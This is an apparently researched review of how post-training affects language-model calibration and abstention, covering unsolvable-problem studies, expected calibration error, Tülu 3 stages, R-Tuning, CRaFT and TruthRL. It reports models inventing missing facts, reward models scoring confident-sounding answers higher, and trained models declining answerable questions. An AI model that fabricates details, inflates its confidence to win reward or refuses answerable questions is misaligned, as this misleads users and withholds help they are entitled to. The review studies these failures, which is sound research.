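Models that write out long chains of reasoning have more opportunities to notice that something is wrong, and also to work around it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models maths problems that were unsolvable, for example because a key number was missing. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. They gave that reply to between 17% and 54% of these problems in the test set.

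The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99 that the problem never mentioned. Other times they repeated their reasoning until they reached the output limit, often after noting that information was missing. For the weakest model, a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters, 28% of replies were made-up answers and 55% never reached a conclusion.

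To test whether the models had recognized that a problem was unsolvable, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it said "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The models could often also explain why a problem was unsolvable, but this is weaker evidence, because asking for the explanation revealed that the problem was unsolvable. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, which doesn't require asking for an explanation. It became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy for most models.

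When the classifier indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, Liu and colleagues inserted a reminder that information might be missing and that the model should say "I don't know" if so. They also let the model stop reasoning early. Abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one or two percentage points in both.

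The reminder was essential for linking the detected problem to a decision to decline. With early stopping alone, the weakest model abstained somewhat more often, but its made-up answers also rose, from 28% to 33%.

Some failures may still happen at the first step. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately in two reasoning models. A language model judged whether each chain of reasoning mentioned that information was missing, and the researchers checked whether the final reply abstained. They tested the original models, versions they had trained by reinforcement learning to abstain when information was missing, and versions they had also trained to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The table shows the results for questions with missing information.

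| Model and training | Problem not mentioned | Mentioned, but answered anyway | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 55% | 27% | 19% |
| With reinforcement learning | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| With judgement first | 11% | under 1% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| With reinforcement learning | 31% | 6% | 64% |
| With judgement first | 27% | under 1% | 72% |

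In both original models, the more common failure was not mentioning the problem. The first step may still have succeeded in those cases, because the activations may register a problem that the written reasoning never mentions. When the reasoning did mention the problem, the original models abstained only about 40% of the time. Gu and colleagues raised that rate to over 99% by making the model commit to a judgement before solving anything. However, the two models then declined 5–8% of the answerable questions, all of which they had answered before.

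### What refusal training leaves unconnected

In each case where abstention improved, the method linked signs of missing information to declining. Gu and colleagues did this through training examples and rewards, and Liu and colleagues with a classifier and a reminder. Refusal training instead links signs of harm to refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, pretraining seems to have produced features for particular dangers, which fine-tuning then linked to more general "harmful request" features that lead to a refusal. Nothing in examples of refusing harmful requests links a missing fact to declining.

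Du and Hu's comparison of base and chat models also supports this. In six base models, the impossibility direction already separated the maths prompts with a mean AUC of about 0.98. Post-training changed its cosine with the safety refusal direction by only 0.04 on average. In a pair of 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the cosine barely changed, although the base model refused harmful prompts too rarely for the researchers to verify its safety direction. Post-training can therefore make a model refuse harmful requests while leaving the impossibility direction almost as far from the safety refusal direction as before.

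Refusal training could still increase abstention by making a model more inclined to decline questions in general, as it may have done in the experiments by Son and colleagues. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, it might strengthen the default "can't answer" features. But such a change might also make a model decline questions it could answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' amplification experiment, the models declined more answerable questions along with the unanswerable ones.

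None of these experiments isolates refusal training, because the chat models also had other post-training. Researchers could test its effect directly by training a base model to follow instructions, then making a second copy whose training also includes safety refusals but no examples of abstention. They could then check whether the second copy has a stronger signal for missing knowledge, and whether it abstains more often at the same signal strength.

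## What each stage of post-training does to calibration and abstention

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning tend to make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies, while supervised fine-tuning has mixed effects. In Tülu 3, a series of open models with a public version from each training stage, preference optimisation clearly raised abstention, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it slightly. Training models to write out long chains of reasoning has lowered abstention much more. Nearly all of these results come from models trained for helpfulness, style and safety together, so they provide little evidence about refusal training itself.

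### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.
$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with one of three confidence levels.

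| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is $0.4\times5+0.2\times20+0.4\times10=10$ percentage points, usually written as 0.10.

This model is overconfident at every confidence level, but it is more accurate at higher levels. Relabelling the levels as 55%, 60% and 85% would reduce the ECE to zero without changing how the answers rank, so a rise in ECE doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Overconfidence does matter if the system uses a fixed threshold. If the original model answered only when its confidence was above 75%, it would still give the 20 answers in the middle row, although only 60% of them are right.

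Some early evidence on language models was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that, with the right prompt, a model can give a probability that its answer is correct, and that this probability becomes better calibrated as models get larger (as summarised in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

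The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On some of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each option with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

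GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost knowledge during post-training. On the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested, it did equally well on average before and after. Its accuracy also rose considerably on TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with wrong answers that sound plausible, such as common sayings. Post-training therefore made GPT-4 less reliable by one measure and more reliable by another.

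Later OpenAI models also gave very high confidence scores. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. These raw scores are a poor basis for abstaining, because no threshold can separate answers that have the same score.

Recalibration, which adjusts the confidence scores after training, can undo much of this. With the method in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades*, the average ECE was below 5% on most tests. Thresholds on the adjusted scores also worked roughly as intended. For example, rejecting every answer with less than 90% confidence should leave an error rate below about 10%. But chatbot users never see the adjusted scores, and recalibration doesn't change whether the model itself answers or abstains.

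### Why preference training and reinforcement learning raise confidence

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that option A is the right answer to a certain kind of question 70% of the time and option B the other 30%, and that the model gives A a probability of $q$. In supervised fine-tuning on the right answers, the average loss is

$$
-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q),
$$

which is lowest at $q=0.7$. The best the model can do is to match the true frequency. If reinforcement learning instead gives one point for each right answer, the expected reward is

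$$
0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q,
$$

which keeps rising until $q=1$. The calibrated model earns 0.58 on average, and a model that always answers A earns 0.70. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper explains this difference by the training losses. The first two versions were trained only with *proper* losses, which are lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate, while DPO's loss is not proper. Even base models with a billion parameters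 or fewer were well calibrated, so good calibration before post-training doesn't seem to require a large model.

The reward can also favour confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide spread of scores, while versions also trained on preferences mostly gave high ones.

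To find out why, the researchers tested the reward models that score answers during training. They took pairs of identical responses and added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even when the response was bad. A model trained on such rewards can raise its score by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

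Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to score good responses higher when they expressed high confidence and bad responses higher when they expressed low confidence. With Llama-3-8B on a test of school maths problems, this lowered the ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The training algorithm was the same, so at least part of the overconfidence came from how the reward model scored responses.

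Researchers have proposed other causes. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration to preference collapse, in which a model concentrates on the preferred kind of response and neglects the alternatives. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to the chat format. Models trained to follow instructions are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The paper also lists sycophancy, where a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user, and grading that rewards guessing. These causes could operate together, and none involves refusing harmful requests.

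### Is supervised fine-tuning safe for calibration?

Comparisons that hold the training data fixed mostly favour supervised fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. The supervised version had an ECE of only 0.034. It also gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones about 88% of the time, compared with 81% after reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning may be able to repair calibration that earlier training has damaged. But the data included examples of the model evaluating answers, which ordinary fine-tuning data may not.

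Supervised fine-tuning can also make calibration worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found this after training on general instruction data, including the mixture used for Tülu 3. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the training answer to alternatives, reduced calibration error in every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

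This is consistent with the proper-loss argument, which implies that a model will be calibrated on questions like those in its training data. An instruction-tuned model has to answer many other kinds. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three datasets, and found that calibration could change substantially from one pass through the training data to the next. The result of a single before-and-after comparison can therefore depend on when training stopped.

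The choice of training examples also affects calibration. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) trained a Qwen model on another model's worked solutions to maths problems, using only those with correct final answers. The trained model's confidence before it began reasoning was barely better than guessing at predicting which problems were difficult, with an average AUC of 0.526 over four maths tests, where guessing would give 0.5. A model trained only on correct solutions has little opportunity to learn which problems it is likely to fail.

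*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two series of models through post-training and found that DPO and RLVR sharply increased the number of confident errors, in one case by a factor of 13.7. These counts need careful interpretation, because training that makes every answer more confident will produce more confident errors even if the ranking of right and wrong answers stays the same. The paper still supports the same general order, with the largest increases coming in the stages after supervised fine-tuning.

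### Abstention stage by stage

Overconfidence and abstention can change independently, though one might expect overconfidence to reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention directly by running 20 models on AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets.

Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or call for an opinion. Others concern recent events or leave it unclear what the user wants. Many lack a necessary detail. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog when a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting everything except the final question from maths and science problems. They left out prompts that call for safety refusals.

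A response counts as abstention if it admits uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. The main score is recall, or how often the tested model abstains when it should. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. Its instructions included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, with a warning that the label could be wrong. This may have biased some judgements towards the label.

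Average recall ranged from 43% to 71%. The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events, but their recall was close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Over-abstention was rare on most datasets.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. The Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose only from 70% to 74%, so these averages don't show much of a contrast between gains in knowledge and gains in abstention.

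Kirichenko and colleagues compared the stages of post-training using the Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1 base models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the training, which had the same three steps the institute later used for Olmo 3.

| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
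| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

DPO had the most consistent benefit, raising recall by 10 percentage points at both model sizes. If overconfidence always reduced abstention, we would expect DPO to lower recall. But a preference pair can, for instance, teach a model to point out a false premise even while the training makes it overconfident in the answers it does give.

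During supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model's recall improved in most categories but fell sharply on questions with missing context, a difference the average does not show. After all of post-training, recall on those questions was lower than in the base model. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few of them. If so, a model could learn to abstain in the situations its developers included in training while becoming more likely to invent a missing detail.

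Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar questions. The Tülu training data includes examples from CoCoNot, and AbstentionBench includes seven groups of CoCoNot's test questions.

RLVR lowered average recall by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. The test's judge misclassifies about one response in eight, so these small drops alone would be weak evidence that RLVR harms abstention. However, experiments on reasoning models found much larger drops.

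### Training models to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they came from. Abstention was an average of 24 percentage points lower in the reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| With reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| With reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

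Recall also fell on maths and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally raised its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Both models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

In the Llama pair, the DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't the direct cause. Imitation could still pass on a tendency to always reach an answer, even though it uses the kind of loss that should favour calibration.

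OpenAI's o1 abstained more often than the two open reasoning models. Its average recall was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and its accuracy was higher (80% compared with 75%). Changing o1's reasoning effort had no clear effect. On science questions with missing context, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to explain why it did better than the open models.

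These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. Later results suggest that the problem persisted in newer models. The AbstentionBench scores that OpenAI reported for o3 and GPT-5 were both below the figure for o1, although OpenAI ran its own tests and may have graded them differently. The two open reasoning models that Gu and colleagues studied in 2026 also seldom abstained before extra training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models, models trained with reinforcement learning and stronger reasoning models were not consistently better with unanswerable questions.

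### Reinforcement learning on questions that always have an answer

A more controlled experiment shows how reinforcement learning can remove abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, and only a correct answer earned a point, so "I don't know" never earned one.

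All four models abstained less after training on all three tests of unanswerable questions. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on maths word problems with no answer. The models' ability to abstain was only modest to begin with, since they did so fairly rarely even before training.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. Another model made these by deleting key information or introducing contradictions. In a check of 300 samples, about 87% of the changes had worked. The table shows the results after training with and without these problems.

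| Model | Unanswerable maths: said "I don't know" | Unanswerable factual questions: said "I don't know" | Answerable school maths: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Both runs used the same algorithm, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably reduce abstention. In the three larger models, adding questions where abstaining was rewarded reversed the effect. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy on harder maths fell by up to 10 points for some models, though that figure comes from a test of only 40 problems.

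All of the factual questions in Shi and colleagues' test were unanswerable, and the only answerable questions were about maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore score 100% on the factual part of the test. This means the results don't justify Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

The skill may also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with an "I don't know" instruction in half the prompts. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Shi and colleagues included such an instruction throughout, so their results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

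### How much of this comes from refusal training

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of refusal training from that of the rest of post-training. During GPT-4's reinforcement learning, for example, OpenAI added safety prompts and used automatic classifiers to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The same stage also trained the model to follow users' intentions and write responses that people preferred. Any of these could have raised its ECE from 0.007 to 0.074.

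A better test is to change only the safety data. *Tulu 3* reports this experiment for supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model. Safety prompts made up about 12% of the full training mixture (roughly 111,000 of 939,000), and the researchers trained another version without them.

| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
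| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Average of all 11 tests other than safety | 57.1 | 56.5 |

The safety data raised the safety score by 18 points and had almost no effect on knowledge. Small gains on TruthfulQA and some other tests roughly balanced small losses in maths. Each version was trained only once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. This is good evidence that safety examples in a large, varied mixture need not make a model less accurate.

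The experiment didn't measure calibration or abstention, so it doesn't answer the main question. Testing the same two models on AbstentionBench wouldn't fully answer it either, because about a tenth of the safety prompts came from CoCoNot, so removing the "safety" data also removed some abstention training. A clean comparison would keep the CoCoNot examples in both models' training data and remove only the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts from one.

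Two studies also improved safety without clearly harming other abilities. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed training examples that made models less safe. One jailbreak method then succeeded 37% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 52% after removing examples at random. Scores for knowledge and following instructions were about a point higher, within the margin of error. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added safety data before post-training began. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut successful attacks from 11.4% to 5.9% and raised the average usefulness score from 63.7% to 75.0%. The gain in usefulness is so large that it probably reflects the additional training as well as its safety content.

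Safety data can have very different effects when it isn't part of a broad mixture. When Son and colleagues trained three models on safety data alone, all three declined more factual questions. Two also lost accuracy on MMLU, which didn't happen in the Tülu experiment. The other 88% of the Tülu mixture may have protected the model's knowledge, but the experiment didn't measure abstention, so we can't tell whether that data also kept the model from declining more questions.

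In the Tülu models, DPO raised abstention recall by 10 points at both sizes, but the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 in the smaller model and from 94.4 to 89.0 in the larger. Many other things changed in the same step, and a fall in an average of six tests doesn't necessarily mean that the models refused fewer harmful requests. Still, the stage that improved abstention most did not improve the safety score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstention improves mainly as a by-product of learning to refuse harmful requests.

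## Training a model to abstain when it does not know

Abstention training can teach a model to decline many of the questions it would get wrong. The methods that have worked all use information about what the model knows or which questions have answers, and examples of refusing harmful requests contain neither kind of information. Abstention training also changes the answers a model gives, and in the most careful comparison so far, its advantage over a good confidence filter came from better answers.

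### Labels that depend on the model

In abstention training, the right label for a question, such as one about Christoph Schlingensief, depends on which model is answering. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) created model-specific labels in *R-Tuning*.

In one method, researchers first asked a pretrained model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then turned each question into a training example that contained the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model was sure. The example ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They fine-tuned the model on these examples. When the trained model gets a new question, it answers the question and then the follow-up, and "I am unsure" counts as abstaining.

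A variant is closer to what people usually mean by abstention. It keeps the correct answer in the training data only for questions the model got right, and replaces the other answers with phrases such as "It is impossible to know". After this training, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters answered 44% of a set of factual questions and got 87% of those right. The pretrained model had got 79% of those same questions right, and 42% of the whole set. These figures imply that the pretrained model would have got only about one in eight of the declined questions right, so the trained model was good at declining questions it didn't know the answer to.

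The abstaining model looks worse when compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A copy of the model trained on the same questions, with all the correct answers left in, got 67% of the whole set right. It must have correctly answered at least two in five of the questions that the abstaining model declined, even if it got all the others right. The labels showed which questions the model could answer before training, but ordinary training would have let it answer many more.

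Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested models on questions with false premises or invented subjects, such as one about the lifespan of the Leogoteo, an animal that doesn't exist. Models trained with the main version declined 87–99% of them. But all of these questions were unanswerable, so the test can't show whether the models also decline questions they could answer.

### Why these models decline too much

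*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which training a model to abstain when it does not know lowered its accuracy over all questions from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. The paper identifies two causes of the drop.

Very similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, but gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The training data then keeps "Chicago" as the label for the first question and uses "I don't know" for the second. The model's activations for the two questions are similar, so it may learn to decline both.

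The other cause is that labels go out of date during training. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Labeling those questions "I don't know" would have taught the model to decline some questions it was becoming able to answer.

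Their method, CRaFT, uses this kind of trial run to choose the training data. It discards questions that the model usually gets wrong but does better on after the trial run. Of the remaining questions that the model usually gets wrong, CRaFT assigns "I don't know" to the ones the model is least certain about. It keeps the correct answers for questions that the model usually gets right and is most certain about. This leaves fewer similar questions with opposite labels.

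CRaFT did not clearly solve over-abstention. Zhu and colleagues compared it with simpler labelling in two Llama models on four tests. In seven of the eight comparisons, the models trained with CRaFT gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, because they declined more questions. CRaFT still scored better on a measure that combines right and wrong answers. For Llama 3 on MMLU, wrong answers fell from 22% to 10% of all questions and right answers from 64% to 53%. Selective risk (the error rate on the questions the model answers) fell from 25% to 15%, but the share of questions it declined rose from 15% to 37%.

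### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can avoid outdated labels because it scores answers that the model writes during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected reward of

$$
p-(1-p)=2p-1.
$$

This is greater than 0 when $p>\tfrac12$, so abstaining has the higher expected score when the model is less than 50% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of one half for abstaining. If abstaining scores $a$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(1+a)/2$. A score of 0.5 raises it to 75%, and −0.5 lowers it to 25%. At −1, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

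The training algorithm doesn't calculate $p$. It has the model write several responses to a question and compares each reward $r$ with the group's average $\bar r$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation $s$ gives the response's *advantage*:

$$
A=\frac{r-\bar r}{s}.
$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group of five responses contains one right answer, two abstentions and two wrong answers. The average reward is −0.2, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If the model later gets three of the five right, abstains once and is wrong once, the average rises to 0.4, so the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The effect of training on abstention therefore changes with the model's ability.

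The table shows how a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters did on factual questions from CRAG without access to documents. The R-Tuning row is for the version that replaces answers with "I don't know". The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
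| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 57% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 30% |

TruthRL removed nearly two thirds of the wrong answers and few of the right ones. R-Tuning also reduced the number of wrong answers, but the remaining answers were less accurate than the released model's. Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone lowered accuracy even more, so the loss seems to come partly from the fine-tuning itself and not just from when the model declines.

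Wei and colleagues also tried labelling questions as unknown if the model failed all 256 attempts to answer them, then rewarding abstention on those questions. When the model had documents to consult, this lowered TruthRL's average score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

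TruthRL concludes that its training method improves models' ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The table can't establish this, because when a model answers fewer questions and a smaller share of its answers are wrong, the cause could also be that it declines more often or answers better.

### Better answers or better choices?

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much each of these explanations contributes. They compared abstention training with a filter that lets the original model answer every question, then withholds the answers with the lowest confidence scores. Adjusting the filter's threshold lets both systems answer the same share of questions (matched coverage).

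At matched coverage, training can reduce errors in two ways. It can correct answers that the original model got wrong, or it can make the model decline questions that the original got wrong. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $r_0$ the original model's error rate and $c$ the coverage after training. Among the questions that the trained model still answers, let $F$ be the number it fixes and $B$ the number it breaks, meaning that the original had them right. Let $D$ be the number of declined questions that the original got wrong. The number of errors left is

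$$
r_0N-(F-B)-D.
$$

Dividing by the $cN$ questions answered gives the selective risk:

$$
R=\frac{r_0}{c}-\underbrace{\frac{F-B}{cN}}_{G_{\text{ans}}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,\underbrace{\frac{D}{(1-c)N}}_{G_{\text{dis}}}.
$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues define *answering ability* ($G_{\text{ans}}$) as the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered, and *distinguishing ability* ($G_{\text{dis}}$) as the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. A filter changes no answers, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero.

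For example, suppose the original model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 200 questions, 160 of which the original got wrong. Among the other 800, it corrects 40 wrong answers but gets 10 wrong that the original got right. That leaves 300 − 160 − 30 = 110 errors in 800 answers, a selective risk of 13.75%. A filter that declined the same 200 questions but left the original's other answers unchanged would leave 140 errors, or 17.5%. Both systems are equally good at picking out the questions the original got wrong, so the difference is entirely due to better answers.

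The researchers measured this for TruthRL in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (two Qwen and one Llama), each on three sets of factual questions. They tried three confidence scores for the filter: the probability of the words in the answer, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and *semantic entropy*, which measures how much ten further answers to the same question disagree in meaning. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

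| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, probability of the answer | 59.47% | about 0 |
| Filter, model's judgement of its answer | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Filter, semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL seems much better than the weakest filter at choosing what to decline. It is no better on average than the strongest filter, and the two are within 1.4 percentage points of each other in all nine cases. Its remaining advantage comes from correcting more wrong answers than it introduces.

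The split is exact arithmetic, but it is based on what the original model would have answered, not on what the trained model knows. If the model learned an answer during training and still declined the question, that would count as a good decision. The figure could therefore somewhat overstate TruthRL's ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

If better answers explain the advantage, training for accuracy alone and adding a filter afterwards should work about as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Their filter was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was right. For each of three abstention-trained systems, the table compares selective risks at that system's coverage. UCPO is a variant of three-outcome training that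 adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

| Coverage matched to | Abstention training | Original model with filter | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training followed by a filter had a lower average risk than every abstention method, by 1.5 to 9.4 points. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than the original model with a filter. The lead over TruthRL is less certain because it comes entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the average difference was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models.

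Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, much as reinforcement learning has harmed calibration in other experiments. The probe was less affected because the researchers trained a new one after accuracy training. Filters also require extra data or computation, since a probe must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers to every question.

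Some older evidence favours learned abstention. One version of R-Tuning labelled a question "unsure" if the model's ten answers to it disagreed. In all 12 comparisons, confidence scores from models trained on these labels did better than a filter based on agreement among ten answers from ordinarily fine-tuned models. But the R-Tuning models' answers were also more accurate, so this result could again come partly from better answers.

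### How much control the reward gives

A filter's threshold is easy to change after training. In principle, developers could set an abstention-trained model's threshold by changing the reward for abstaining, but this worked poorly in experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should give confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, but in eight of the nine cases, the resulting models' coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points.

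The researchers also tried rewards closer to −1 with one Qwen model. The model answered almost everything at −1. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards. By the arithmetic above, a reward of −0.9 should still encourage a model to answer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be right.

Part of the reason may be the division by the standard deviation. If a group contains four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is exactly 2 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9. Questions the model gets right one time in ten will often produce groups with no right answer, and in those groups, training encourages abstention equally strongly at either reward.

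Wei and colleagues had more success when they gave a Llama model documents to consult. The model declined 15% of the questions when the reward for declining was −0.5, 24% when it was 0, and 34% when it was 0.5. The documents may explain the difference, since the other experiments tested only what models could recall.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also learn to abstain on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *Abstain-R1* trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to do this and to explain what was missing. For example, if a problem defines $x$ and asks for $x^2+y$, the model should point out that $y$ is undefined.

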